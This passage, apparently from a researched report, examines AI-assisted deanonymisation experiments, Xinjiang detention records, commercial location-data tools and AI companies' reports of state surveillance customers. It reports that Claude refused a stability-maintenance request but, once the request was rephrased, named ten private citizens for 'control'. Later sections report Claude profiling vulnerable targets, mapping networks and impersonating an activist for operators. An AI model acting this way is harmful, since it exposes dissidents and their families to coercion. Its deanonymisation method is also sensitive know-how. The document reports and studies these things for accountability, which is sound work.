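Deanonymisation means finding the real person behind an account or record that carries no name. Lermen and colleagues first tried it with models that searched the open web. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, and removed names, web addresses and other direct identifiers from a summary of what each had written. The models identified 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost $1 to $4, or $1.50 to $6 per correct identification. Lermen and colleagues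 estimate that the same search could take a human investigator hours.

They then matched accounts within fixed sets of candidates, which let them measure how accuracy changed with scale.

| Test by Lermen and colleagues | Candidates | People found | Guesses that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News user to real name | open web | 67% | 90% |
| Scientist in an anonymous interview to real name | open web | 9 of 33 | 82% |
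| LinkedIn profile to Hacker News account | about 89,000 | 45% | 99% |
| Reddit user's comments before and after a one-year gap | 10,000 | about a third | 99% |
| Reddit user's film comments in two sets of forums | 9,781 | 3% | 99% |

An older matching method, adapted from a study of film ratings, found 0.1 percent of people in the LinkedIn test. At 90 percent precision, raising the number of candidates from 1,000 to 89,000 reduced the share of people Lermen and colleagues found only from 68 to 55 percent. They extrapolate to about 45 percent among a million candidates, but this is so far beyond the data that the estimate is rough at best.

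The system found people more often when they had written more. In the film test, it found 3 percent of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more, again at 90 percent precision. Telling the model to reason for longer doubled the share of film commenters it found at 99 percent precision. Later, more capable models will therefore probably do better.

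The interview test came closest to real conditions, because the scientists had spoken on the understanding that their names would not appear. Anthropic had published 125 such transcripts after removing some details. Another researcher had earlier identified six of 24 scientists, and Lermen and colleagues believe they identified nine of 33. They had to judge the matches by hand, and counted two other answers from the model as wrong. In the remaining 22 cases the model refused or gave no name.

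Such a search produces a name, which is only the starting point for finding relatives, but other people's names helped to find it. When Lermen and colleagues cleaned the Hacker News profiles, they left in the names of people connected to the user because they considered these too general to identify anyone on their own. Serge described the same weakness in the letters that the Okhrana copied. If Tomas wrote under a false name, a remark about his uncle's lorries could lead to him as surely as his own address.

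*Value Faces* (Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) tested whether a conversation reveals what kind of relationship it belongs to. Eighteen volunteers supplied 79 chat histories with friends, relatives, colleagues and others. A language model rated the values that each volunteer expressed in each conversation, such as achievement, security or tradition. A second program then used only those ratings to guess which of the volunteer's relationships a conversation came from. Its odds of guessing correctly were twice those of chance. For someone with four relationships, that would mean being right about 40 percent of the time instead of 25.

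The signal is weak, but the program never saw the words in the messages, so it could not use clues such as "Mum" or "see you at the office". A model that reads the messages would have much more evidence. Koo and colleagues built the system to help people reflect on themselves. To protect the volunteers, they used servers they managed to run an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run outside the developer's control. A hostile user could do the same to keep an AI company from seeing their work.

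### The distance from test to field

The people in these experiments mostly cooperated. Volunteers in the phone research installed an app, and the Michigan volunteers uploaded their own chats. The Hacker News users had published their identities, and Lermen and colleagues accept that such people are easier to find than most anonymous users. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should hold for other accounts even if the share of people found does not. That seems reasonable for people who are careless, but less certain for people who try to deceive. The exiles who staged a quarrel on the phone or sent messages home through an aunt left traces that would mislead software about which ties were strong.

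The researchers also knew that there was an answer to find. Every Facebook user in the main dispersion test had a partner, and nearly all the matching tests included the right account among the candidates. Lermen and colleagues estimated that if only one search in 10,000 had a true match, a simpler version of their system would still find about 9 percent of the people who had one, with 90 percent of its guesses right. They warn that this estimate varies a good deal when matches are rare. But they also cite a study in which language models identified people well from Wikipedia text but struggled with anonymised court decisions, from which editors had deliberately removed details.

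A secret police force has no complete record of people's relationships to check its inferences against. The Hamas officers who thought Fasfous's clients in Israel were suspicious had the right phone numbers but the wrong explanation, and they could not have discovered their mistake from the call log. A state with a household register can check inferred kinship ties against it, and it can send someone to ask. For friendships, affairs and debts, the only check may be an interrogation, which harms the person whether or not the guess was right.

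Most of the samples came from American universities, or from platforms whose users wrote largely in English. The survey participants on X lived mainly in Britain, the United States and a few other Western countries. The operator in Anthropic's report read messages in Arabic about people from Xinjiang, and none of these experiments tested how accurate inferences from such messages would be. Unrelated people might be mistaken for relatives, since Arabic speakers often call a friend "brother" and many languages use "uncle" for any older man. A household register might reveal such a mistake, but only for families the state has registered correctly.

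The larger gap is that the experiments measured closeness, not power. They looked for friends, partners and accounts belonging to the same person, and none tested whether one person could make another change course. A patron may seldom ring his clients. If Josef deals with his drivers through a dispatcher, the call log will show the dispatcher at the centre of the firm, and friend lists may not show Josef at all. Someone who is afraid of a local official may ring him promptly whenever he asks, which looks like devotion in a record of numbers and times. Even a correctly identified tie may not be useful for coercion. The officials in Dongyang had accurate lists of relatives, but most of the protesters stayed in their tents.

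A government could do better than the researchers in some respects. It can combine call records, locations and registers that no university could obtain, and it can keep collecting for years. It also may not need the first guess to be right. Creţu and colleagues' software put the correct subscriber among its top ten 77 percent of the time. That is a poor basis for an arrest in a country with independent courts, but the list is short enough for police who are willing to question all ten people, at least nine of whom would be the wrong ones.

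## Leaked records and examined software from systems in use

In those experiments, researchers knew whether a guessed tie was real, and nobody was detained because of a wrong guess. Records from working police systems show which ties officials wrote down and whom they locked up, but outsiders can seldom check whether a particular tie existed or mattered. The fullest records come from Xinjiang, the region of north-western China where most Uyghurs live and where the government began mass internment in 2017.

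### The circles around each detainee

In 2019 someone inside Xinjiang leaked a 137-page table, which researchers call the Karakax list after the county it covers. Zenz (2020), in *The Karakax List*, counted 311 people in it whom officials had sent to internment camps. All of them had a relative who had gone abroad and not returned. Officials used the table to decide who could leave the camps, so they recorded about eight other adults for each detainee. The table includes 2,802 adults in total and hundreds of children.

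One long column describes the people around each detainee. The "circle of relatives" covers parents, parents-in-law, spouse, children, brothers and sisters. Officials noted their jobs, their current behaviour and whether they were in a camp or prison. The "community circle" usually covers a few neighbours or friends, and often gives only the number in detention. For the "religious inheritance circle", officials wrote down who had taught the detainee about Islam and how often the detainee prayed, fasted or went to the mosque. *Ideological Transformation* (Anderson, Morgret and Szadziewski, 2020), a second study of the list, cites the entry "religious knowledge comes from grandfather" as a ground for suspicion.

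The Okhrana charted the relationships of Savinkov, who organised assassinations. In Karakax, officials charted those of a long-distance taxi driver they had interned because he was often away and talked to many people. They cited "complicated" networks of relationships as a reason for interning other detainees.

Of the 2,802 adults, 656 had been in a camp, detention centre or prison at some point. Excluding the 311 detainees, the share is still about one in seven. This share does not apply to the whole county, because officials listed these people only for their ties to someone in a camp.

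Officials more often listed people because of family ties than cited those ties as the reason for sending someone to a camp. Anderson and colleagues counted 115 cases in which officials cited having too many children or having them too close together, and 91 in which they cited being an "unsafe" person born after 1980. Officials cited being related to a prisoner 12 times and being related to someone abroad only four times. Relatives mattered much more when officials considered whether to release someone.

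### How relatives' conduct affected release

Zenz used the last verdict on each of the 311 people. Officials approved release for 74.3 percent and told another 13.2 percent to finish a minimum year first. The remaining 12.5 percent had to stay or go to harsher detention. Officials mentioned the family's behaviour in 59.7 percent of all cases, and in 67 percent of those where the person had not already left the camp. In several cases, the only reason they gave for a favourable verdict was that the family's behaviour had improved.

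The entries record that officials recommended releasing one detainee whose thinking had been "greatly transformed", but later withdrew the recommendation, partly because the family had been late for the community's flag-raising ceremonies. They kept another person in the camp because six of seven close relatives were also in detention. They kept a third because they expected revenge over a brother who had become paralysed, apparently while in a camp himself.

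By Kalyvas's reasoning, the rule about flag-raising could secure obedience, because a family could bring someone home sooner by attending. Officials also imposed a penalty for already having six family members in detention, which relatives could do nothing about.

The reason for which officials had originally interned someone also made a difference.

| Original reason for internment | Share whom officials then kept interned |
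|---|---|
| All 311 people | 12.5% |
| Religion | 25.3% |
| Any link abroad | 21.0% |
| A link abroad, with no religious reason | 6.3% |
| A link to people in detention | 16.7% |
| "Untrustworthy" | 5.2% |

When Zenz controlled for age and several of these reasons at once, only religion clearly reduced a person's chance of release. His model left most of the variation unexplained, and he attributes much of this to officials' opinions of the detainees and their families. That is plausible, since officials mention families so often in their verdicts, but he had no separate measure of how families behaved. Some officials may have decided first and found a reason afterwards. In one case, officials recommended release because the relatives behaved very well, then reversed the recommendation because family relationships were "complicated". They recommended release again in the same words, then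 reversed that too.

Officials kept monitoring people after their release and could send them back. Of the 230 people with a release verdict, 38 were to go to work in an industrial park. Officials let one detainee work in such a park but refused to let that person "graduate".

### Is the list genuine?

Zenz works for the Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation, and Anderson and colleagues wrote for the Uyghur Human Rights Project. Both organisations campaign against Beijing's policies, so it matters how the document was checked. Zenz compared the identity numbers in it with other local government files, official websites and a database that a Chinese facial-recognition company had left unsecured. He found 349 matches, and in 337 of them the name and other details also agreed. He located three of the four camps on satellite images.

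He also calculated that anyone inventing numbers at random would have had practically no chance of producing so many real ones. He accepts that this does not rule out a forger with access to real identity numbers. But such a forger would also have needed to know the campaign's internal vocabulary and imitate the untidy typing of many clerks entering Uyghur names in Chinese characters, so forgery is very unlikely.

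The clerks' mistakes give a rare measure of error in a working relationship map. Of 1,815 identity numbers in the list, 29 had too many or too few digits, all of them belonging to people in the circles rather than to the detainees themselves. Clerks also entered one detainee's number for the father of a different detainee, which could attach a stranger's record to that family. The error rate of 1.6 percent is a minimum, because it leaves out numbers that looked correct but belonged to the wrong person, and recorded ties that did not exist.

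China describes the camps as vocational training centres, according to the Oudtshoorn Courant (2020), a South African newspaper. Around the time the list appeared, the government said it had released everyone. Human Rights Watch, a New York campaign group, replied that some former detainees were now in forced labour and that others had disappeared into prisons. The list partly supports the government's claim about releases, since officials had approved most of them. It is harder to reconcile with the description of the camps, because it recorded details irrelevant to vocational training, such as how often a detainee's father prayed.

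### The police app

Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) examines a phone app used by officials in Xinjiang. The app connects them to the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a central system that gathers data from cameras, checkpoints, phones, petrol stations and home visits, and alerts officials to people it flags. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app in early 2018 and hired Cure53, a security company in Berlin, to reverse engineer it. Because they had no password and did not connect to the police servers, they could see the questions, menus and categories that officials saw, but not any actual person's record or how the central system works.

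Several of the categories concern ties to other people. Under the heading "Four Associations", the platform alerts officials to people linked to a case, a fugitive, someone abroad or someone under special watch. A separate list has 13 types of "problematic" individuals, and all except "others" describe people related to somebody else, such as a person who had been abroad for more than 30 days, could not be reached by phone or had taken out a new phone number. If Lena, in the invented family, bought a new SIM card, her relatives could expect a visit from officials.

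When officials investigate someone, the app prompts them to enter the names, identity numbers and phone numbers of the person's family members, and how each is related to the person. Each visit therefore adds people to the database who could later be the subject of an alert.

Human Rights Watch found that much of this ran on simple rules. For example, if someone other than the registered owner drives a car, the platform prompts an official to investigate. It concluded that the platform might be less sophisticated than the authorities advertised, but could not tell whether the central system analysed the data in more complex ways. The app does not show that the police were inferring unrecorded friendships, as Eagle, Pentland and Lazer had done at MIT. Research grants from a police-linked laboratory in Xinjiang in 2017 suggest that they wanted to, since the topics included using phone and checkpoint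 data to study how people interact.

Former residents described the effects on families. A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Nur said his relatives' identity cards had set off alarms at checkpoints ever since police detained him. Aylin, a woman living abroad, said her mother had used her son's identity card to buy a SIM card so that she could call Aylin. Police detained the mother and son two days later. The app's rule about phones in someone else's name may explain their detention, but Aylin could not have known which alert, if any, led to it.

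### The people whom the platform flagged

The Aksu list comes closer to showing what the platform did. This spreadsheet from Aksu prefecture, dated around late 2018, has more than 2,000 names and is titled "List of IJOP Trainees", after the platform's initials. It gives each person's date of detention, a reason, and the batch in which the platform picked them out. According to Radio Free Asia's *China Big Data Program Identifies Uyghurs for 'Arbitrary' Detention*, its Uyghur service passed the list on.

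Human Rights Watch (2020) found that the platform had flagged most of these people for their relationships or communications, or for being related to, travelling with or staying with someone the authorities considered suspicious. Human Rights Watch withheld some exact figures to protect the source. For about a tenth of the people, just over 200, officials gave terrorism or extremism as the reason, without alleging that any of them had committed or planned violence. Roughly four in five of them were listed because they were related to someone who had shared forbidden material or was in detention for such offences.

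In one case, Human Rights Watch was able to check the tie. Officials had detained a woman it calls Ms. T for "links to sensitive countries". They recorded four calls from a foreign number in March 2017, with their length in seconds. Human Rights Watch called the number and reached Ms. T's sister. The platform had correctly identified a close tie, which was entirely innocent. Her sister has had no direct contact with the family since then. She heard through an intermediary that Ms. T was working in a factory, and believes it is against her will.

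Families abroad recognised 18 names on the spreadsheet as their immediate relatives. Human Rights Watch found 14 of the spreadsheet's 27 Chinese mobile numbers on WeChat, in most cases with names, photographs or places that fitted Uyghurs from Aksu. This is good evidence that the people are real. The claim that the platform flagged them is an inference from the spreadsheet's title and columns, and Human Rights Watch says the platform "apparently" did so.

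Even with every name confirmed, nobody can calculate a false positive rate from the list, because it doesn't define a correct result, such as a planned attack. Officials held people for being "generally untrustworthy" and sent one man to a camp because they could not eliminate their suspicion of him. These criteria provide no way to show that the system flagged someone wrongly.

### The labour behind the platform

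Zenz calls the arrangement very labour-intensive. From 2014 the government sent 200,000 officials into villages to visit families and collect information. In early 2017, instructions for Hotan, the prefecture that includes Karakax, made each official responsible for 40 households. The teams worked through the day and met every evening to assess what they had heard. Seven or eight people, with a police escort, visited households that officials distrusted.

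Officials entered what they learned on visits, the platform combined it with police data and sent back names, and the officials went out again. According to a leaked bulletin, the authorities in four southern areas of Xinjiang interned 15,683 people in one week of June 2017 after notifications from the platform. That week fell in the busiest period of the campaign, so it is a poor guide to other months. In the Karakax list, officials fairly rarely cited the platform as a reason for internment, perhaps because they preferred to write down a person's supposed fault.

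Tired officials did the work badly. One of them told Human Rights Watch in 2019 that local arrest quotas had led colleagues to detain drunkards and people who argued with neighbours, and to accuse them of extremism. Later the teams asked leading questions to save effort. If the platform had lost track of a villager, they asked whether he had been working in his fields, and if he said yes, they recorded that all was well. This is one anonymous account, but the persuaders in Dongyang behaved similarly when they sat in a pavilion instead of making their visits. In Xinjiang the answers went back into a database that other officials relied on.

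Zenz argues that a system like this can last only as long as the government can pay and trust large numbers of officials willing to intrude on their neighbours. He saw this dependence as its main long-term weakness. Human Rights Watch cites government reports that officials have also used the data to vet applicants for police jobs and poverty relief, much as Iraq's Ba'ath Party consulted its files when someone applied to a police academy.

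### Who supplied the software

Link-analysis software produces on screen the kind of chart that the Okhrana's specialists drew on paper. It shows people, phones and addresses as points and the ties between them as lines, and updates the chart as new records arrive. An Associated Press investigation published by Fortune (2025) found that American companies had sold billions of dollars' worth of technology to Chinese police, government agencies and surveillance companies over 25 years.

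One of the products was IBM's link-analysis program, i2. According to MarketBeat's summary of the investigation, leaked emails show that IBM's agents in China sold it throughout the 2010s to the Xinjiang police, the Ministry of State Security and many other police units. One agent, Landasoft, then copied it and deployed its own version. IBM described any dealings with Chinese agencies as "old, stale interactions". It said it knew of no current abuse of its older systems and that any such misuse would be outside its control.

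According to The Independent, the reporters checked the leak by searching for the phone numbers in it and comparing the material with public information. They also found Chinese company records confirming that Landasoft was a reseller of i2. In the emails, Landasoft staff said they had copied IBM's program and adapted it for the Chinese market.

The emails are strong evidence of the sales and the copying. The Associated Press goes further and describes Landasoft's software as central to the mass detentions in Xinjiang. That claim rests on a wider reading of the leaked material, and sales records cannot show which charts led to which detentions. Human Rights Watch traced the platform and its app to suppliers other than Landasoft, both belonging to a state-owned military contractor. Both accounts could be true, since police in a region of that size could use several programs together. The copying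 also matters for export controls, because Landasoft no longer needed IBM's software once it had its own version.

### Location records from advertising

Outside China, police can buy data on people's movements without building their own platform. Many phone apps send advertising companies a user's location and a number that identifies the phone. *Uncovering Webloc* (Christl, Perry and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, describes Webloc, a surveillance tool built on these records. The Israeli company Cobwebs Technologies launched it in 2020, and the American company Penlink has sold it since the two merged in 2023. A 2021 sales proposal promised data from 500 million devices, and a later contract document promised records going back three years.

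The addresses where a phone is kept at night and during the working day roughly identify its owner. Notes on a 2022 version of Webloc also describe a tool for finding connections between devices from the places they have visited. Crandall tested that kind of inference on photographs, but the vendor's documents contain no such test.

The evidence about Webloc varies a good deal in strength.

| Basis | What it supports |
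|---|---|
| Contracts, public records or official statements | purchases by US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US Navy and several US police forces |
| Leaked proposal and press reports | purchase by El Salvador's national police |
| Documents and anonymous sources of a Hungarian journalist | use by Hungary's domestic intelligence service since at least 2022 |
| Police accounts of particular cases | use in Tucson, Arizona, and Goliad County, Texas |
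| Vendor's documents alone | the tool for finding connections, and how well any of it works |
| Location of the company's servers | possible customers in many other countries |

Penlink told Christl and colleagues that some of the products they described no longer existed, and that Webloc holds only location data tied to device identifiers. Christl and colleagues could not verify this. Penlink also said that its customers use its products to find kidnapped children, fight trafficking and identify possible terrorist threats.

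Tucson police bought the product for sex-trafficking cases and also used it to investigate a series of burglaries and cigarette thefts. They searched for phones that had been near several of the crimes. This led them to a bar where the suspect worked, an apartment the phones kept returning to, and a woman who turned out to be the suspect's former girlfriend. The case is stronger evidence than marketing material that such data can expose a personal tie. In Goliad County, an analyst looking for a suspected people smuggler found six phones that had been at both an immigration checkpoint and a shop named on a receipt. The sheriff did not say whether any of them led to an arrest. Some or all of the phones may have belonged to other customers who had driven the same road.

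Both inquiries started from a suspected crime, the first of the four conditions that separate detective work from coercive control. It is less clear that a court authorised them. A spokesman for the sheriff of Pinal County, Arizona, which also bought Webloc, said his office had obtained no warrant. Tucson's police also used the system to monitor protests when presidential and vice-presidential candidates visited, and nothing in their account suggests they suspected each protester of an offence.

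Christl and colleagues accept that much advertising data is inaccurate, but argue that this hardly matters for targeted surveillance as long as the target's phone is in the data. That holds for following one known phone, but less so for inferring relationships, because a location that is wrong by a street can place two strangers in the same house.

### Immigration enforcement

ICE bought licences worth up to $2.3 million to use Webloc and Tangles, the same company's tool for searching social media, for the year from September 2025. The unit that uses them belongs to ICE's criminal investigation branch, and its stated purpose is to "support domestic and international investigations into cross-border crimes". In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security's internal watchdog found that ICE and other parts of the department had broken federal law in how they bought phone location data. ICE said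 it stopped using such data late that year. In March 2026, 72 members of Congress called for an investigation into new purchases made without warrants.

The contract shows that ICE has Tangles and gives its stated purpose, but it does not show that agents have traced the relatives or housemates of people they want to deport. Tangles is designed to investigate people's associates, and leaked training manuals explain how to identify groups through their mutual friends or workplaces. In 2020 the Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, used Tangles to compile files on Black Lives Matter protesters in Portland, according to an internal report that a senator published. That is a reason to ask how ICE uses the product.

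New Zealand's immigration service used Tangles from 2019 to 2024. An internal audit mentions a known people smuggler among the targets. The minister defended the software's use as protection against people who might pose a risk, when the agency was handling 600,000 visas a year. A smuggler's contacts are an ordinary subject for an investigation, but a general search for people who might pose a risk would include many applicants whom nobody suspects of anything.

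### A cartel and an official's phone

In 2025 the US Justice Department's inspector general, relaying the FBI's account, reported that a Mexican drug cartel had hired a hacker who watched people going in and out of the American embassy in Mexico City and picked out an FBI official. The hacker used the official's phone number to obtain call records and location data, and used the city's cameras to see whom the official met. According to an FBI agent on the case, the cartel used this information to intimidate and, in some instances, kill possible informants and witnesses. The published version of the report does not give the number of victims or explain how investigators connected the deaths to the phone records.

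## AI companies' reports of surveillance users, 2025 and 2026

Most of the evidence on police systems came from leaks, contracts and one dismantled app, but companies that offer AI models as an online service can examine what a customer typed and what the model answered. Since February 2025, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have published accounts of customers who appeared to be doing surveillance for a state. Neither company can usually tell what a customer did with an answer after copying it.

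### OpenAI's customers in China

OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts that probably belonged to people in China. They wrote in Chinese, during Chinese office hours, and at a pace that suggested manual typing. Some wanted sales material for a tool that, by their account, read posts on X, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms, picked out calls to demonstrate about human rights in China, and passed them to the Chinese authorities. They had ChatGPT proofread claims that the findings had reached Chinese embassies and agents watching protests in the United States, Germany and Britain. *OpenAI Uncovers Evidence of A.I.-Powered Chinese Surveillance Tool* (Metz, 2025) reports that Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, called the tool the first AI-powered surveillance tool of its kind that the company had uncovered.

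One account used ChatGPT to debug the monitoring tool's code, but ChatGPT did not do the monitoring. The code mostly called an open-weight model from Meta, and OpenAI does not know whether anyone ever ran the code. The users in this case relied on AI mainly to write software, and also to write some promotional text. The claim about embassies comes from a sales pitch and may be exaggerated.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) comes closer to the subject of relationships. One user, probably connected to a Chinese government body, wanted a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn when "high-risk" people classed as Uyghur-related were travelling. The proposal did not define the category, which might well have included Ms. T, whom officials in Aksu detained over phone calls from her sister.

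Two other users asked directly about ties. One wanted to know who funded an X account that criticised the Chinese government, and the other wanted the names of the people behind a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT returned only public information, which answered neither question. But in a later experiment by Lermen and colleagues, models with web access named two-thirds of a group of forum users who had made little effort to hide their identities. OpenAI thought the people it banned were individuals trying out ChatGPT, not offices that had adopted it.

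OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user who seemed to be writing for an office, and whom OpenAI linked to someone associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on "cyber special operations" against critics at home and abroad. The drafts mentioned 300 operators in one province, similar teams in others and more than 100 tactics. They also described staff using open-weight models on their own machines for monitoring, profiling and translation. ChatGPT edited the reports but did none of the three jobs that matter for a relationship map.

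Much of the work in these drafts needed people. Officers might make false accusations about a suspect to an employer or a landlord. Plain-clothes officers put up hostile posters near the homes of one critic's relatives, photographed the posters, and circulated the pictures online as if they were genuine. This proxy punishment required no relationship data beyond the relatives' addresses.

OpenAI could confirm some of the user's claims from public evidence. The drafts described a campaign to spread the rumour that the dissident Jie Lijian had died, and Voice of America's Chinese service had reported in 2023 that fake obituaries and gravestone pictures of him were circulating. OpenAI had no similar way to check the story about the posters. Public harassment is easier to confirm than pressure on a family, so the best-documented part of these operations is probably not the most harmful.

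The drafts also recorded failures. Of more than 50,000 posts by the user's unit on Western platforms, fewer than 150 drew over 300 shares or comments. An official who admits this to a superior is easier to believe than a salesman, but internal reports can also exaggerate. In Dongyang, persuaders counted a few minutes near the protest camp as a visit.

OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes a later group of accounts that asked the model to draft the concept of a system for monitoring "key persons" on social media. The users' vocabulary matched that of China's public security system, but OpenAI could not establish whom they worked for. The model wrote about 500 words of general advice on storing data and nothing on how to collect it.

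### Reading messages for weak points

Anthropic's report of September 2026 contains the cases closest to relationship mapping. One operator followed Uyghurs in Syria through more than 100 WhatsApp groups to look for informants. Some Uyghurs there had recently joined Syria's new army, and the operator offered money to people who might have access to their units and would report on them.

Software separate from Claude copied the messages. Claude then extracted what people had written about themselves and others, matched accounts on different platforms to the same person, and mapped the networks among them. It profiled people who seemed open to an approach because they were short of money, cut off from their families or disillusioned. It drafted messages to targets in Syrian Arabic, translated their replies as they arrived, and played the part of an Arabic-speaking consultant who checked that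 the deception sounded right.

The operator still had to choose the mission, gather the messages and conduct the conversations, and Anthropic suspects that a case officer would then have taken over the recruits. The mark against people with relatives in Xinjiang was kept for possible later use. Anthropic reports offers of payment but no threats against anyone's family. It does not know whether anyone agreed to inform.

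In the second case of this type, one operator, working with a group of accounts, had Claude read sources in several languages and fill in Chinese-language dossiers on religious figures across Asia. The targets included Catholic cardinals, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, members of the Tibetan administration in exile and people linked to Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. Some were private citizens, including an instructor at a college affiliated with Falun Gong. Each dossier had spaces for the target's activities concerning China, scandals, and *zhuāshǒu* (roughly, a handle to grab someone by), a term the Chinese party-state's United Front Work Department uses for exploitable leverage.

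Haji Bakr's spies also collected scandals, but they had to live in the villages they reported on. Here, AI extracted the material from published text, while a person chose the targets and supplied the template. According to Anthropic, a unit that once needed many teams of analysts had become a single office producing thousands of investigations a month. It gives no headcount for the old teams, so readers can't calculate how much labor this saved. If one operator did run the desk, even 2,000 dossiers a month would leave about five minutes to check each one. A language model also rarely leaves a space blank unless someone tells it to, so it tends to fill in a template's space for leverage even when none exists.

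In a third case, someone at a Chinese police academy tried to have Claude produce a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the official term for suppressing unrest. Claude refused, but after the user rephrased the request, it wrote guidance that named ten private citizens for "control". The measures included intercepting people on their way to file petitions, coercive summonses, and close monitoring of their movements and messages. Anthropic does not say whether police applied any of these measures to the ten, and the guidance may have been only an academy exercise.

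### Deciding which accounts matter

Two units in Iran used Claude through 16 accounts. One unit ran a social network analysis on 155,216 tweets. This method looks for the important people in a group from the pattern of links between them, and here it produced a list of 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. The analysis was relationship inference, or close to it, since nobody had written down who led the Iranian opposition online.

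Anthropic does not describe how the unit defined a link, or whether anyone compared the 39 accounts with people already known to be important. Such analyses usually treat a reply or a repost as a tie, but people also reply to accounts they despise. Like the call logs and friend lists in the experiments, the data show attention, not influence over what people do. A famous exile may have thousands of followers in Iran without influencing what any of them do.

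The unit could use the list only if it could connect the accounts to people. Both units fed information into a case-management system called Arman, in which a person's file listed their national identity number, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and had a tab labelled "action". The first unit used Claude to build a web interface for the system. The second, based in Qom, used Claude to write software that tied accounts and phone numbers to real identities, including a browser add-on that was disguised as a prayer-time calendar and collected people's identities from social networks. Anthropic did not see what people chose to enter under "action".

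One of the units belonged to an organisation that claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a year, or about 17 a day. Seven departments with offices across the provinces could manage that without AI, so the figure reflects the organisation's ambition rather than how much Claude helped.

Another Iranian user, who worked on software for state systems, analysed a private Telegram group with 244 members. The group's messages had been exported the same day, and the user built tools to work out how the members were connected. Of Anthropic's cases, this one most resembles the Okhrana's charts. It also relied on an old method, because someone with access to the group, such as a member or an officer holding a member's phone, had to copy the messages first.

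Anthropic traced one operation to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled group that opposes the Iranian government, though it could not verify how far the group's leadership controlled the work. The operators had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by an activist, imitate his style, and hold political conversations in his name with his contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to Claude. The operators then analysed nearly 52,000 messages from these conversations and compiled psychological profiles of dozens of people inside Iran. If the Iranian police obtained those profiles, the people in them would be in danger.

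Officials who want to reach Tomas through his sister Ana normally have to pressure her. This case adds the possibility that, with enough of her messages, they could write to him as Ana without her knowing. The impersonation would probably work only until the two next spoke on a Sunday, but a single conversation can be enough to learn where someone lives.

### A system for a whole country

A consultant used Claude to build Lakana 360 for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform collects call records, text messages and voice calls. It can also recognise a speaker's voice on a different SIM card, flag people who use encryption, and monitor particular areas for listed individuals.

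Voice recognition weakens one of the few precautions available to ordinary people, because someone who buys a new SIM card keeps the same voice. It would also help to build a relationship map by linking one person's contacts across several numbers. The 25 million cards it covers belong to fewer than 25 million people, because many people own more than one. Flagging encryption is less precise, because many people encrypt their messages only because a popular app does it automatically, and Anthropic does not say how the platform distinguishes them from anyone else.

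Claude was used to write software. The agency's staff decide which numbers to look up and what to do with the results. Anthropic cites the US State Department and Human Rights Watch on Malian security services detaining and abducting opposition figures, journalists and civil society members, but does not connect any of these cases to the platform.

### What happened to the people on the lists

The companies' attributions vary in strength, and so does their evidence of harm.

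| Case | Who the company thinks was behind it | Harm to targets |
|---|---|---|
| Protest-monitoring tool (OpenAI, 2025) | people probably in China; no agency named | none seen; OpenAI does not know whether the tool ran |
| Uyghur travel warnings (OpenAI, 2025) | a user probably connected to a government body | none seen; a proposal only |
| "Cyber special operations" (OpenAI, 2026) | a user linked to someone in Chinese law enforcement | public harassment partly confirmed; pressure on families claimed by the user |
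| Uyghurs in Syria (Anthropic) | aligned with the Chinese government; low confidence that it was a contractor | attempts at recruitment; outcome unknown |
| Religious affairs desk (Anthropic) | aligned with the Chinese government; one user claimed to be an information security officer for the Chinese state | none seen |
| 39 accounts (Anthropic) | Iranian paramilitary and domestic security bodies, with high confidence | none seen for the 39 |
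| Lakana 360 (Anthropic) | Mali's intelligence service, through a consultant probably based in Bamako | platform in place; no individual case |

The low confidence in the Syrian case is about whether the operator was a contractor or an arm of state security. Anthropic does not qualify its statement that the operation was aligned with the Chinese government.

Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen (2026) give the most careful outside analysis of the cases in *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression*. All three work with the Citizen Lab, and Michaelsen was one of the researchers who interviewed exiles about pressure on their families. According to *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026), a news article on their commentary, they see four changes. AI replaces some of the linguists, analysts and engineers that repression abroad used to need.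 It turns scattered public information about a diaspora into reports that reconstruct personal networks and identify vulnerabilities. It becomes routine office work that a few staff can supervise. Its results can support physical surveillance, coercion and the recruitment of informants.

Customers' requests to Claude are direct evidence of the first three changes. The evidence for the fourth is mostly what the output could be used for, and Pundyk and colleagues caution that Anthropic's report does not show that the reconnaissance led to physical attacks. In the clearest example, a Chinese state security bureau asked for the route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, including where it would gather and end. Anthropic did not report that anyone followed the marchers.

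A lack of observed harm is weak evidence that none occurred. The company loses sight of an operation when it bans the account, and most pressure through relatives happens in person or by phone. The man in the Netherlands whose brother called him on police orders would not have appeared in any AI company's logs. To connect a dossier to a threat, somebody would have to find the person named in it and ask, as Human Rights Watch did when it called the number listed beside Ms. T's name.

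Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told Axios for *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* that AI was making surveillance cheaper and more efficient rather than fundamentally changing whom governments target. The main targets fit his account, since Beijing has pursued Uyghurs, Tibetans and Falun Gong for decades. But lower costs can also lead governments to monitor more people for the same reasons. The college instructor may have been worth a dossier only once it took a few minutes to compile, and the seven or eight relatives around her may be next. The cases don't settle this, because nobody has the same desk's list of targets from before it used Claude.

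### One company's view of its own customers

Before these reports, warnings about the use of AI against exiles were based largely on what the technology could do. Four months before Anthropic's report, Harrison and Wisniak (2026) wrote in *How AI is Powering Transnational Repression* that AI systems could map diaspora networks and identify their leaders, but that knowledge of actual use was incomplete. Victims take risks when they report abuse, and governments do not explain their systems. The companies' reports are valuable because they record real requests.

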